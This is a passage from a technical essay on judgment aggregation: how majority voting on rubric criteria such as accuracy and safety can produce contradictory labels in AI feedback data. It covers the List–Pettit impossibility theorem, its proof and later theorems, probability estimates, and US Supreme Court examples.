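The first term is the probability that every criterion gets a majority, and the second is the probability that the verdict "acceptable" does. Whenever the verdict gets a majority, every criterion does too, so the difference is the probability that every criterion gets a majority but the verdict does not. The top row below matches List's table, and the other figures are new calculations from this formula.

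| Criteria | Chance of a yes on each | 3 raters | 11 raters | Very large group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 9% | 22% | 25% |
| 2 | 60% | 12% | 40% | nearly 100% |
| 2 | 90% | 4% | 1% | nearly 0% |
| 10 | 90% | 47% | 85% | nearly 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 28% | 25% | nearly 0% |

The chance of a contradiction looks modest with two criteria and three raters, but it is much larger with ten criteria, even when raters say yes 90% of the time. Adding raters in the ten-criteria case raises the chance from 47% to 85%, because a larger group gives a better estimate of what the whole pool thinks, and the pool's own majorities contradict each other. About 90% of the pool accept each criterion, but only 35% accept all ten.

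According to List's results, if raters are right more often than not, a majority of a large group will correctly judge that a response fails a criterion, and a majority will also reject the response overall. The votes in large groups contradict each other only when the response meets every criterion and the raters are moderately good at recognising this. The pattern is weaker with three raters. If each rater is right 70% of the time on each criterion, the chance of a contradiction is 13% for a response that is accurate and safe, and 5.6% for one that is accurate but unsafe. So contradictions will tend to involve good responses, which a developer would want to keep.

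### Raters who judge the criteria together

The weakest assumption here is that a rater's judgments on different criteria are unrelated. List says his results depend heavily on it. If everyone who judges one criterion correctly also judges the other correctly, the two majorities consist of the same people and there is never a contradiction.

Suppose 70% of raters judge a response accurate and 70% judge it safe. If the two judgments are independent, 49% of raters accept it on both criteria, 21% on accuracy alone and 21% on safety alone. With three raters, this gives the 13% chance of a contradiction above. If instead 60% accept it on both and 10% on each one alone, the chance is 3.6%. If 40% accept it on both and 30% on each one alone, the chance is 21.6%. The approval rates for accuracy and safety are the same in all three cases, so a developer can't tell from those rates alone how often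 the labels will contradict each other.

It is hard to guess how common contradictions are. Raters who like a response may be generous about everything, which would make contradictions rare. But a panel with a doctor and a copy editor may well split in a way that produces them, because each notices faults the other misses. Developers can measure how often this happens in their own data if they keep each rater's separate answers.

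The share of yes answers can rule out a contradiction without any of these assumptions. A rater who rejects a response must say no to at least one criterion, so a majority against the response requires at least one no from more than half of the raters. With two criteria, those noes make up more than a quarter of all answers, so there can't be a contradiction if at least 75% of the answers are yes, however they are distributed among raters. With ten criteria, the threshold is 95%.

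Wenmackers, Vanpoucke and Douven (2014), in *Probability of Inconsistencies in Theory Revision*, estimate a much lower probability. In their model, a person's theory is the set of possible states of the world they have not ruled out, and they revise it by averaging it with the theories of people whose views are close enough. The chance that this leaves someone with an inconsistent theory is always below 2%, and it shrinks as the number of people or issues grows, the opposite of what happens in List's model when raters usually say yes. The difference comes mostly from what counts as an inconsistency. In their model, a theory is inconsistent only if it rules out every possible state of the world, and each additional issue doubles the number of states. Raters with a rubric answer one question at a time rather than comparing states of the world, so List's model is closer to what they do.

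List also compared the doctrinal paradox with cycles in majority preferences. Researchers have found few convincing cycles in large electorates, which a mild assumption can explain. If voters are even slightly more likely to pick the best option than any other, the chance of a cycle approaches zero as the electorate grows. But under an equally mild assumption about judgments, that people do better than chance on each premise but not much better, the chance of a doctrinal paradox approaches 100% as the group grows when the premises are true.

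List used a study of a 1990 California referendum as evidence. Voters decided on three related environmental propositions, accepting two and rejecting one, but fewer than 6% of the sampled voters had voted for that combination. The result shows that majority voting on each question separately can produce a combination that hardly anyone supports, though it isn't quite a doctrinal paradox, since nobody asked the voters about a conclusion that depended on all three. The published version of List's paper, *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions* (2005), concludes that the paradox is likely under plausible conditions. That conclusion depends on moderate competence and fairly independent judgments being common, and he had no data on either.

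### Groups whose members differ

List assumes everyone has the same probabilities, but a real pool contains strict raters and lenient ones. Liu and Xia dropped this assumption by adapting smoothed analysis, a way of analyzing the worst case after adding random noise. Computer scientists developed it to explain why some algorithms work well in practice despite very poor worst-case performance.

Liu and Xia's model starts with a set of probability distributions, each describing one type of person. One type might accept both criteria 64% of the time, for example, and another 70%. An imaginary adversary assigns a type to every member of the group to make a contradiction as likely as possible. Each member's answers are then drawn at random from the assigned distribution, independently of everyone else's. The members' underlying tendencies can therefore be related in any way, and only the noise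 has to be independent. They also consider an adversary who makes a contradiction as unlikely as possible. For any group drawn from these types, the probability of a contradiction lies between these two extremes.

Their theorem covers any number of premises, any rule linking the premises to the conclusion, and voting thresholds other than a simple majority. It requires that every type has some chance of giving every combination of answers. Under this condition, the worst-case probability can behave in only four ways as the group grows:

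- It is exactly zero, because no profile of that size produces a contradiction. A group of one is an example.
- It shrinks exponentially.
- It shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the size of the group. This happens only when the conclusion merely restates or negates one of the premises, so that the votes can disagree only if there is a tie.
- It stays above some fixed positive level however large the group becomes.

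The best-case probability has the same four possibilities. For a rule like "acceptable if and only if accurate and safe", it realistically either declines exponentially as the group grows or doesn't decline. Which one happens depends on the average member. If some mixture of the types has majorities for accuracy and for safety but not for both together, the adversary can choose that mixture, and the risk never goes away. Mixtures exactly on the boundary, with a tied vote, are dangerous too, because random noise can push them across it. If every possible mixture is safely clear of the boundary, the risk soon becomes negligible.

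Two of their examples use this rule. In one, some types of people are equally likely to hold any of the four judgment sets, while others accept both premises 32% of the time, each premise alone 32% of the time, and neither 4% of the time. In their simulations, the probability of a contradiction approaches 100% in the worst case and 25% in the best case as the group grows. In the other example, the types accept both premises 64% or 70% of the time, and the worst-case probability is roughly 0.3% in a group of 100, according to the curve they fitted to the simulations. Their theorem settles a question that List's proofs had left open. If raters judge by tossing coins, the probability of a contradiction under majority voting either stays above a fixed level or is zero, depending on how the conclusion is linked to the premises.

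These results show under what conditions contradictions would be common, but not whether any actual voters meet those conditions. Liu and Xia note that empirical work has lacked datasets because the classic applications, such as trials, are rare, private and high-stakes, and they tested the theorem only on synthetic data. The theorem also describes how the probability of a contradiction changes as groups grow, but a response usually gets a handful of raters at most, so the exact formula above is more informative.

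### Contradictions in the US Supreme Court

The best record of real cases comes from the US Supreme Court, whose nine justices publish their votes and their reasons. *Logics for modelling collective attitudes* (2017) retells one case, which depended partly on whether a confession had been coerced. The most systematic search is in Matthew Hitt's 2014 doctoral dissertation, which *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* describes and builds on. Hitt started with decisions from 1946 to 2010 in which no single opinion had majority support, and kept the 155 in which the justices had either split in an unusual way or dealt with several legal issues. He coded these by hand and classified 146 as discursive dilemmas.

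This is a little over two cases a year. The Court decided roughly a hundred or more cases a year for most of that period, so the share is probably about 2%. If nine judges decided two issues by tossing coins, their majority votes would contradict each other about 20% of the time. The actual share must be lower partly because many cases are decided on a single issue, and partly because a judge's views on related issues tend to go together.

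Hitt's count is probably too low, because his filters could catch only certain kinds of cases. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports another search for one kind of dilemma, in which a majority agreed on an intermediate reason but not on what supported it. OpenAI's o3 model proposed 24 such decisions and the researchers confirmed 15 of them, only four of which were on Hitt's list. A few of the others are too recent for Hitt to have included, so the two counts aren't directly comparable.

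In most of these decisions, unlike in the contract case, a majority of the justices favours one side for different reasons, and a majority rejects each reason. This is the contract case with yes and no swapped, and List showed that the same probabilities apply to it. It could happen in AI feedback if a guide told raters to remove any response that was inaccurate or unsafe. Rater 2 would vote to remove the fever answer because it is unsafe, and rater 3 because it is inaccurate. A majority would then vote to remove the answer, even though a majority judged it accurate and a majority judged it safe.

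*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* also distinguishes sharp dilemmas, in which a majority rejects each reason, from fuzzy ones. In a fuzzy dilemma, some justices are silent about a reason, so no reason has majority support, but majorities haven't rejected all of them either. Raters who leave boxes unticked will create the same ambiguity.

Some of the dilemmas may not be genuine, since justices may not say what they really think. The Court's rate also might not carry over to raters. The Court hears difficult cases, on which disagreement is likely, but the justices read each other's drafts and can adjust their opinions, which raters working alone cannot do. The rate also changes with the institution. Hitt, in *Inconsistency and Indecision in the United States Supreme Court*, found that such unreasoned judgments became much less common after institutional changes that the justices had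 lobbied for, as the Court took on fewer cases. He thinks the drawback is that the Court now leaves more disputes unresolved.

When the Court does contradict itself, later judges have to decide what it meant. The best-known example is a 1949 case, National Mutual Insurance v. Tidewater Transfer, about whether residents of the District of Columbia could sue people from other states in federal court. Five justices upheld the law that allowed it, but on two different grounds, neither of which had a majority. Some later courts followed the justices' votes on the issues, while others followed the outcome. District residents can still sue in federal court, but there is no agreed explanation of why.

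*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* compared how later courts cited 14 such decisions. The courts treated reasons that a majority had supported slightly more favourably than the reasons of the largest group of justices on the winning side. The majority's reasons fared better in nine cases, worse in three and equally well in two. The sample is small and the difference is modest, but it suggests that judges who inherit a contradictory decision tend to rely on the parts that a majority supported and discount the rest.

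## The List–Pettit theorem and its proof

A developer who finds that her majority labels contradict each other might try a different voting rule, such as requiring two-thirds support or unanimity. List and Pettit's 2002 theorem shows that a large family of such rules, including majority voting, cannot solve the problem. It applies to any group of at least two people whose agenda contains two basic propositions, P and Q, the compound proposition "P and Q", and its negation, "not both P and Q". For such a group, no aggregation rule that satisfies universal domain, anonymity and systematicity always produces a collective judgment set that is complete, consistent and deductively closed.

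The labelling guide from the fever example has an agenda of this kind. P is "the response is accurate" and Q is "the response is safe". The guide calls a response acceptable if and only if it is both, so "acceptable" is equivalent to "P and Q" and "unacceptable" to "not both P and Q". List and Pettit note that other logical connectives in place of "and" give a similar result.

### The conditions

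Halpern and colleagues describe alignment as partly a search for fair principles for incorporating people's different values. The theorem's conditions are candidates for such principles, and a developer could want each of them for practical reasons.

Universal domain requires the rule to work for every combination of individually rational answer sheets that the raters could hand in. The guide allows 64 such combinations from three raters and 1,024 from five. The developer doesn't want a procedure that fails on the responses that divide her raters most. Those may be the ones that matter, because disagreement can reflect culture, language or region, as Chua and colleagues argue. List and Pettit call this condition "scarcely contestable".

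Anonymity requires the labels to stay the same if the raters swap sheets. It stops one rater's quirks from shaping a whole dataset and lets an auditor recompute the labels without knowing who gave which answer. List and Pettit find it compelling too, but it is easier to doubt for AI feedback than for a committee of equals, because some raters know more than others. But giving raters unequal weights will not prevent contradictions. According to a later theorem that List reviews, if the developer drops anonymity and keeps the other conditions, the only rules left always copy one particular rater.

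Systematicity combines two conditions, which List calls independence and neutrality. Independence requires the group's judgment on a proposition to depend only on the raters' judgments on that proposition. If the developer rewords the accuracy question and some raters change their answers to it, the safety labels should not change. Independence also protects against tactical answers. If the developer derives the verdict from the votes on accuracy and safety, a rater who wants the response to fail can mark it inaccurate even though he found no errors. Dietrich and List proved that a rule prevents this kind of manipulation if and only if it satisfies independence and an extra supporter never causes a proposition to lose.

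Neutrality requires the same standard for every proposition. If two votes out of three are enough for "accurate", they must also be enough for "safe", "acceptable" and "unacceptable". This is attractive because it stops the developer from biasing the results by making some answers harder to reach than others.

The last requirement is that the group's judgments be complete, consistent and deductively closed, as each rater's are, because the developer has to act on them. The majority labels in the fever example are consistent by List and Pettit's narrow definition, since "accurate", "safe" and "unacceptable" do not include both a proposition and its negation. But they are not deductively closed, because "accurate" and "safe" together entail "acceptable", which is missing. If the developer adds it, the response is labelled both acceptable and unacceptable.

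Majority voting satisfies the three conditions on the procedure. So do the unanimity rule, a two-thirds threshold and even minority rule, which accepts whatever fewer than half of the raters accept. But each can produce collective judgments that are incomplete or inconsistent.

The theorem assumes that every rater judges every item. A panel working through a rubric does this, but much other feedback is not collected that way. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) argue more generally that established results about voting need adjustment before they apply to RLHF.

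### The proof

The published proof is List's, shortened following a suggestion from Marek Kaminski. It assumes that some rule meets all the requirements and derives a contradiction in two steps.

The first step shows that the rule's decision on a proposition can depend only on how many raters support it. By systematicity, the rule decides each proposition from the pattern of yes and no answers to it, using the same function for every proposition. By anonymity, rearranging the raters doesn't change the decision, so the function can use only the number of yes answers. Every rule that satisfies both conditions can therefore be described by a list of numbers. It accepts a proposition if the number of supporters is on the list and rejects it otherwise. With five raters, the list is 3, 4 and 5 for majority voting and just 5 for the unanimity rule. If two propositions have equally many supporters,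 the rule must accept both or reject both, even if the supporters are different people.

The second step finds a profile for which this is impossible. Universal domain guarantees that the rule has to deal with it.

Suppose first that the number of raters, *n*, is even, and that half of them accept both P and Q while the other half reject at least one. "Acceptable" and "unacceptable" then have *n*/2 supporters each. If the rule accepts both, the result is inconsistent, and if it rejects both, the result is incomplete.

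The developer could settle this tie by treating tied responses as unacceptable, but she would then be treating a proposition and its negation differently, which neutrality forbids. With an even number of raters, the questions don't need to be connected, since an equal split on accuracy alone would cause the same problem. The theorem would be of little interest if it were only about ties.

An odd number of raters can't tie on a yes-or-no question, so in this case the proof has to use the logical connection. It divides the raters as follows.

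| Raters who accept | How many | P | Q | "P and Q" | "Not both" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both P and Q | (*n* − 1)/2 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Only P | 1 | yes | no | no | yes |
| Only Q | 1 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Neither | (*n* − 3)/2 | no | no | no | yes |
| Supporters | | (*n* + 1)/2 | (*n* + 1)/2 | (*n* − 1)/2 | (*n* + 1)/2 |

Each rater's set of judgments is rational. P, Q and "not both P and Q" have the same number of supporters, so the rule must accept all three or reject all three.

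- If it accepts all three, then it accepts P and Q, and deductive closure requires it to accept "P and Q" as well. The group now accepts both "P and Q" and its negation, which is inconsistent.
- If it rejects all three, then it rejects "not both", and completeness requires it to accept "P and Q". Deductive closure then requires it to accept P, which it has rejected.

Either way the result is irrational, so no such rule exists.

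With three raters, the division is one who accepts both P and Q, one who accepts only P, one who accepts only Q, and nobody who rejects both. This is the fever example again: "accurate", "safe" and "unacceptable" have two supporters each, so majority voting accepts all three. Minority rule accepts their opposites, which have one supporter each, so the response comes out as inaccurate, unsafe and acceptable.

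Suppose two of five raters accept both P ("accurate") and Q ("safe"), one accepts only P, one only Q, and one neither. "Accurate", "safe" and "unacceptable" then have three supporters each, so majority voting contradicts itself again. If the developer raises the threshold to four votes, the rule accepts none of these propositions. It doesn't accept their negations either, since each has only two supporters, so every question stays open. The theorem doesn't distinguish between these failures. It shows only that no rule meeting its conditions can avoid both on every profile.

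### What does not follow from it

The theorem concerns what a rule can guarantee, not how often contradictions occur. One profile that produces a contradiction is enough to show that a rule doesn't work on every profile. How often such profiles come up depends on the raters and the responses, as List's calculations showed.

The theorem also does not imply that every rule fails on every profile. When all the raters submit identical sheets, majority voting returns that sheet, and it also gives rational answers for some groups that disagree. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, proved that the paradox and the impossibility both disappear if the profiles are restricted to those in which the raters can be ordered, for example from strictest to most lenient, so that on every question those who say yes are all on one side of those who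 say no. If the number of raters is odd, the majority's answers are then the middle rater's answers, which are rational because hers are. The raters in the proof's profile cannot be ordered this way.

It would also be a mistake to conclude that majority voting is worse than its rivals. With three raters, there are only 16 possible lists of winning numbers, which is few enough to check them all. Twelve of them sometimes accept both a proposition and its negation, or neither. The unanimity rule is one of these, and it leaves at least one question open on 60 of the 64 profiles. The other four always choose exactly one proposition from each pair. This is how often each of them breaks the guide's rule that "acceptable" means accurate and safe:

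| Winning numbers of supporters | Profiles with a contradiction |
|---|---|
| 2 or 3 (majority voting) | 6 of 64 |
| 1 or 3 | 24 of 64 |
| 0 or 2 | 32 of 64 |
| 0 or 1 (minority rule) | 38 of 64 |

Majority voting does far better than the other three, which are hardly sensible rules. If there is only one question, it has a strong claim to be the right method. List and Pettit begin a 2004 companion paper with Kenneth May's 1952 theorem that, for a choice between two alternatives, majority voting is the only procedure that works for all combinations of votes, treats voters alike, treats the alternatives alike, and responds positively to a change of vote. The difficulty arises only when a group has to answer several connected questions. The theorem also doesn't rank majority voting against procedures that break one of its conditions, such as deriving the verdict from the votes on the two criteria.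 That comparison has to rest on other grounds, such as which procedure gets more answers right.

### Irrational raters

The theorem still applies to real raters, who are less careful than those in the proof. Some will mark a response accurate, safe and unacceptable because they skimmed the guide. List and Pettit call their assumption that individuals are rational "a tough constraint that will not often be met in practice", but they point out that it makes the theorem stronger. A rule that must also accept irrational sheets still has to handle every profile of rational ones, including the profile in the proof.

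Removing profiles might help, but only if the developer removes the right ones. Universal domain covers all 64 profiles from three raters, but the proof needs only the six ways of assigning the three sheets in the fever example to the raters. These are also the profiles on which majority voting gives contradictory results. If all six can occur, the theorem holds for three raters whichever of the other 58 the developer removes. Training raters to follow the guide doesn't remove any of the six, because all three sheets already follow it.

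### The case against systematicity

List and Pettit concede in a note that systematicity is "undeniably a demanding condition". They defend it as a requirement to treat all propositions even-handedly, but it is not obvious that the propositions in a labelling guide should be treated that way.

Neutrality is easier to question than independence. A developer may well want "safe" to need more support than "unsafe", since releasing a dangerous answer is worse than losing a good one. She could label a response safe only if every rater says so, and unsafe otherwise, and do the same for "accurate" and "acceptable". This rule always gives an answer, and its labels are always consistent under the two-criteria guide, because all the raters call a response acceptable exactly when all of them call it accurate and all of them call it safe. The rule satisfies universal domain, anonymity and independence.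 It breaks only neutrality, because with three raters "safe" needs three votes and "unsafe" needs only one.

In the same note, List and Pettit asked whether their result would still hold if a rule could treat propositions of different logical forms differently. The rule just described shows that it doesn't hold on an agenda this small. But the rule no longer works if the guide also asks whether the response meets at least one of the two criteria. If half of the raters accept only accuracy and the other half accept only safety, they all say yes to the new question, but the rule labels the response inaccurate and unsafe. This fits List's warning that relaxing neutrality alone is not enough in general, especially for more complex agendas. The rule also lets a single strict rater fail any response.

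One objection to independence, the more troublesome half of systematicity, is that it stops a group from taking account of how strong its majorities are. Suppose 21 raters assess a response, of whom 9 accept it on both criteria, 10 only on accuracy and 2 only on safety. They vote 19 to 2 that it is accurate, 11 to 10 that it is safe and 12 to 9 that it is unacceptable, which is a contradiction. The obvious repair is to give up the judgment that the response is safe, since that judgment won by only one vote. No systematic rule can do this, because it would require comparing the vote on safety with the votes on the other questions. The computer scientists Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis call systematicity disputable for roughly this reason. They would replace it with conditions that include "swap optimality", which favours the better supported of two possible results.

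List and Pettit's 2004 paper contains a deeper objection. Under independence and anonymity, the outcome depends only on the totals for each question, and very different panels can produce the same totals. In the fever example, two of three raters say "accurate", two say "safe" and one says "acceptable". Suppose that in another panel two raters mark the response accurate, safe and unacceptable, while the third marks it inaccurate, unsafe and acceptable. All three have broken the guide, but the totals are identical. A contradiction in the majority labels is surprising for the first panel but expected for the second, and a rule that uses only the totals must treat the two panels alike.

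List and Pettit leave open whether to keep the conditions and explain the paradox by the lost information, or to decide that the conditions were a bad idea. The mathematician Donald Saari had taken the second view about preference rankings, arguing that a procedure that can't distinguish rational inputs from irrational ones can't guarantee rational outputs.

Saari's argument is too strong when applied to judgments. Suppose the developer counts only the votes on accuracy and safety and then applies the guide herself. She can't tell the two panels apart either, but she gets "accurate, safe, acceptable" for both, which the guide allows. She avoids the contradiction by letting the votes on two questions settle a third, which independence forbids. List likewise thinks relaxing independence is arguably the most compelling way out, although it makes tactical answers possible again.

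The point about totals still matters for how developers store their data. The developer needs the individual sheets, not just the number of yes answers to each question, to see that the second panel misread the guide and ask those raters to try again.

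## Which sets of questions are affected

List and Pettit's theorem is about agendas that contain two basic propositions and their conjunction. Few labelling guides have exactly that structure, so a developer needs to know which other sets of questions are affected. Later researchers worked this out by studying which answers on an agenda contradict each other.

### The smallest contradictions

A set of propositions is minimally inconsistent if its members cannot all be true together, but leaving out any one of them removes the contradiction. The fever guide makes a response acceptable if and only if it is accurate and safe. Besides the trivial pairs of a proposition and its negation, it has three such sets:

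- "acceptable" and "inaccurate"
- "acceptable" and "unsafe"
- "accurate", "safe" and "unacceptable"

"Acceptable", "inaccurate" and "unsafe" also contradict each other, but that set isn't minimal, because "acceptable" and "inaccurate" clash on their own.

With an odd number of raters, majority voting gives consistent results on every profile exactly when no minimally inconsistent set has more than two members. This result goes back to Nehring and Puppe. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, Grandi and Porello, 2012) gives a short proof.

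If every minimally inconsistent set of propositions is a pair and each rater is consistent, the majority labels are also consistent. A contradiction among them would have to include two incompatible propositions, each accepted by a majority. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one rater, so that rater would have accepted both propositions and been inconsistent.

Now suppose that one of the sets has at least three members, including X and Y. Just under half of the raters accept everything in the set except X, the same number accept everything except Y, and the one remaining rater accepts X and Y but rejects another member. Nobody accepts the whole set, so each rater can be consistent, yet each member has majority support. The fever example is the case with three raters, where X is "accurate" and Y is "safe".

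Logical links between questions therefore cannot make majority answers contradictory as long as every contradiction contains two answers that contradict each other. This is why majority labels could never violate the weaker guide, which required a passing response to be accurate and safe but did not require every accurate and safe response to pass. Under that guide, the only contradictions are "passes" with "inaccurate" and "passes" with "unsafe".

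### Labels, scales and menus

Unrelated yes-or-no labels pass the test. Suppose raters check whether a response names a drug interaction, gives the right dose and recommends a pharmacist, and the guide allows any combination of answers. A contradiction can arise only between a label and its own negation. Majority voting therefore gives consistent results however many labels there are, and so does any other rule that gives exactly one answer to each question.

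With numerical scales, the result depends on how the developer codes the scores. Suppose three raters give a response 1, 3 and 5 on a five-point scale. If the developer treats the scale as five propositions ("exactly 1", "exactly 2" and so on), a majority rejects each one, although the response must have some score. If she instead uses "at least 2", "at least 3", "at least 4" and "at least 5", the only logical conflicts are between pairs, such as accepting "at least 4" while rejecting "at least 3". Majority voting is then consistent and gives the response a 3. Nehring and Puppe (2007) point out in *Consistent Judgement Aggregation* that majority voting on "at least" propositions like these amounts to taking the median.

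This recoding doesn't work for a menu without a natural order. If a form asks for a response's main fault and offers "factual error", "unsafe advice" and "rude tone", three raters may pick three different options, and a majority again rejects each one. Most developers would instead choose the option with the most votes. This avoids the contradiction but breaks independence, because whether "unsafe advice" wins depends on how the other votes split. That dependence seems harmless here, so independence is not equally attractive for every set of questions.

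A developer can list the contradictions on short forms like these by hand. Endriss and colleagues proved that deciding whether an arbitrary agenda is safe for majority voting belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be even harder than NP-complete ones. They add that software for problems of this type has improved a lot, so the result matters more for long lists of formally stated principles than for rubrics.

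### Chains of entailment

If an agenda fails the test, the developer might look for a rule other than majority voting that still decides each question by the votes on that question. Whether an acceptable rule exists depends on two further properties of the agenda.

One of them concerns how some answers logically require others. A proposition *p* conditionally entails *q* if *p*, together with some set of other propositions on the agenda, entails *q*. These other propositions must be consistent with *p* and also with the denial of *q*, so that they do not entail *q* by themselves. An agenda is path-connected if a chain of conditional entailments leads from every proposition on it to every other, negations included.

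On the fever agenda, "acceptable" entails "accurate". "Accurate", together with "unacceptable", entails "unsafe", because an accurate response can be unacceptable only if it is unsafe. "Unsafe" entails "unacceptable". No chain of entailments leads from an unfavourable answer back to a favourable one, because that would require a minimally inconsistent set with two unfavourable propositions, and each of the three sets listed above contains only one. The agenda is therefore not path-connected.

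The set of questions becomes path-connected if the guide also asks whether the response meets at least one of the two criteria. "Inaccurate" and "meets at least one" together entail "safe", which gives a path from negative judgments back to positive ones. The menu of faults is also path-connected, because denying two of the options forces the third, and so are rankings of three or more options.

Call a group of raters winning for a proposition if the proposition passes when they accept it and everybody else rejects it. List shows that if *p* conditionally entails *q*, any group that wins for *p* also wins for *q*, so a group that wins for one proposition in a chain wins for every later one. Suppose a group that wins for *p* accepts both *p* and *q*, everybody else rejects both, and all the raters accept the helpers. A reasonable rule adopts the helpers, because their support is unanimous,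 and adopts *p*, because the group wins for it. Consistency then requires the rule to adopt *q*, although only that group supports it.

On the fever agenda, any group that can get a response marked "accurate" can also get it marked "unsafe", but the reverse need not hold, so rejecting a response can be easier than accepting it. On a path-connected agenda, the chains run in both directions, so every proposition must have the same winning groups. An independent rule on such an agenda is therefore systematic, even if we don't assume neutrality.

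The rest of List's argument shows how such a rule comes to depend on a single rater. Take a minimally inconsistent set {X, Y, Z} and two winning groups, G and H. Suppose the raters in both G and H accept X and Y but reject Z, the rest of G accept X and Z but reject Y, and everyone outside G accepts Y and Z but rejects X. X passes because exactly the members of G support it. Y passes because all the members of H support it, perhaps with others. Z must then fail, but only the raters in both G and H rejected it, so the overlap of G and H is also a winning group.

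Since this works for any two winning groups, the raters who belong to all the winning groups also form one. That group can't be empty, because a proposition that everybody rejects doesn't pass. If a proposition accepted by a rater in that group failed, the raters who rejected it would be a winning group without her, which is impossible because she belongs to every winning group. So whatever she accepts passes, and she is a dictator.

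One step in this argument assumed that a winning group still wins when more people join it. A developer can require this condition, called monotonicity, directly. Without that requirement, the step needs the agenda's second property, even-number negatability, which means that some minimally inconsistent set becomes consistent when two of its members are negated. The fever agenda has this property because negating "accurate" and "safe" in the set "accurate", "safe" and "unacceptable" gives "inaccurate", "unsafe" and "unacceptable", which is a permissible sheet.

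Agendas without the property are rare. According to List, they are equivalent to agendas whose only logical words are "not" and "if and only if". Suppose a guide calls a reply compliant if and only if the answers to "does it give medical advice?" and "does it carry a warning?" match. Every permissible sheet of answers to the three questions then has one or three yeses. With three raters, a peculiar rule that answers yes to a question if an odd number of raters do is always consistent. The raters' yeses add up to an odd total, so an odd number of questions get a collective yes, and the guide permits every sheet with one or three yeses.

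The same rule did badly on the fever guide and is unsuitable here too, because a winning proposition can lose when it gains a second supporter. If the developer requires monotonicity, only dictatorships remain for this guide too.

### The theorems after 2002

Pauly and van Hees showed in 2006 that dropping anonymity from List and Pettit's conditions leaves only dictatorships. Others then weakened systematicity to independence and asked which agendas still force a bad rule. Nehring and Puppe had already answered this for monotonic rules in 2002, in work on voting. Dietrich and List, and independently Dokow and Holzman, covered rules that need not be monotonic. *Propositionwise judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List 2013) filled most of the remaining gaps.

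Every row of the table assumes that the rule accepts all profiles of rational sheets and always returns a complete and consistent sheet. The rows after Pauly and van Hees also assume at least three raters. "Unanimity" means that if all the raters hand in the same sheet, the group adopts it.

| Theorem | Other conditions on the rule | Condition on the agenda | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
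| List and Pettit, 2002 | systematicity, anonymity | two basic propositions and their conjunction | none |
| Pauly and van Hees, 2006 | systematicity | the same | dictatorships |
| Pauly and van Hees, 2006 | independence | a richer agenda, with both "P and Q" and "P or Q" for any two basic propositions | dictatorships, and rules that ignore the votes |
| Nehring and Puppe, 2002 | systematicity, monotonicity | a minimally inconsistent set of three or more | dictatorships |
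| Dietrich and List, 2007 | systematicity | the same, and even-number negatable | dictatorships and inverse dictatorships |
| Nehring and Puppe, 2002 | independence, monotonicity, unanimity | path-connected | dictatorships |
| Dokow and Holzman, 2010 | independence, unanimity | path-connected and even-number negatable | dictatorships |
| Nehring and Puppe, 2007 | independence, monotonicity, every consistent sheet a possible result | criteria and the verdicts that follow from them | oligarchies for some verdicts, dictatorships for the others |
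| Dietrich and List, 2013 | independence, unanimity | two camps, as on the fever agenda, and even-number negatable | oligarchies, including dictatorships |
| Dietrich and List, 2013 | independence, unanimity, anonymity | chains lead from some proposition to its negation and back | none, if the number of raters is even |

In the ninth row, an agenda has two camps if chains connect all the propositions within each camp and each proposition is in the opposite camp from its negation. On the fever agenda, the two camps are the favourable and the unfavourable answers. If chains also run between the camps in both directions, the agenda is path-connected.

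An oligarchy is a rule with a fixed group of raters, the oligarchs, and a default answer to every question. The collective answer to a question differs from the default only if all the oligarchs reject the default. A dictatorship is an oligarchy with only one oligarch.

The results from Nehring and Puppe's 2002 theorems onwards are exact, so if an agenda lacks the stated property, some rule outside the last column meets the conditions. A developer can therefore also use the table to find agendas that allow other rules. The fever agenda is one, because it is not path-connected.

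### When every criterion must pass

Many rubrics work like the fever guide but have more criteria. When a response passes if and only if it meets all ten criteria, those criteria and "fails" form a minimally inconsistent set of eleven, so majority voting can produce inconsistent results. The rule that kept the two-criteria guide consistent still works for any number of criteria. Under that rule, the group accepts a criterion or the verdict "passes" if every rater accepts it, and otherwise rejects it.

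The rule always gives exactly one answer to each question, whether the number of raters is odd or even, because either all the raters say yes or at least one says no. Its answers are also consistent. If it accepts every criterion, then every rater accepted every criterion and so passed the response, and the rule passes it too. If it rejects some criterion, then at least one rater rejected that criterion and so failed the response, and the rule fails it too.

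As before, the rule is not neutral, because one rater is enough to reject. In the fever example, it labels the response inaccurate, unsafe and unacceptable. Most raters also found the response unacceptable, but only one of the three found it inaccurate and only one found it unsafe.

Less severe thresholds do not work. Suppose there are *n* raters, and "accurate" needs *a* votes, "safe" needs *s* votes and "acceptable" needs *v* votes.

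- Everybody who accepts the response also calls it accurate, and possibly nobody else does. For "acceptable" never to pass without "accurate", *v* must be at least *a*. In the same way, *v* must be at least *s*.
- If *a* raters call the response accurate and *s* call it safe, as few as *a* + *s* − *n* may say both, and only they call it acceptable. For the verdict to follow from the criteria, *v* can be at most *a* + *s* − *n*.

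Since *a* is at most *v*, the second condition gives *v* ≤ *v* + *s* − *n*, so *s* must be at least *n*. The same reasoning shows that *a* must be at least *n*, and then *v* must equal *n* too, so every threshold is unanimity. For example, suppose there are three raters and each criterion needs two votes. Only one rater may have voted yes on both criteria, so one vote would have to be enough for "acceptable". But then a response could pass when two of the three raters thought it inaccurate.

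Nehring and Puppe's 2007 theorem extends this beyond threshold rules. Any rule for this format that satisfies independence and monotonicity, and that can produce every consistent sheet, is an oligarchy whose default is to reject everything. A developer with five raters therefore cannot require four votes out of five. She could let two senior raters decide, each with a veto, but she would then have to ignore the other three.

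The drawback of the unanimity rule is that it gives every rater a veto. Suppose a response meets all ten criteria, and each rater wrongly marks each criterion as failed 5% of the time, with all errors independent. A single rater would pass the response 60% of the time. Under the unanimity rule, three raters would pass it 21% of the time and five raters 8% of the time, so adding raters makes the labels less accurate.

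The veto is useful when missing a fault is much worse than rejecting a good answer. If each of three raters independently misses a dangerous instruction 20% of the time, all three miss it less than 1% of the time. The rule suits a short list of serious hazards much better than a long list of stylistic criteria.

The rule can also override a unanimous judgment. All three raters in the fever example think the response is accurate or safe, yet the rule labels it neither. Dietrich and List consider rules that settle each question separately and preserve unanimous agreement of this "one or the other" kind. They show that if an agenda has a minimally inconsistent set of three or more propositions, the only such rules are dictatorships.

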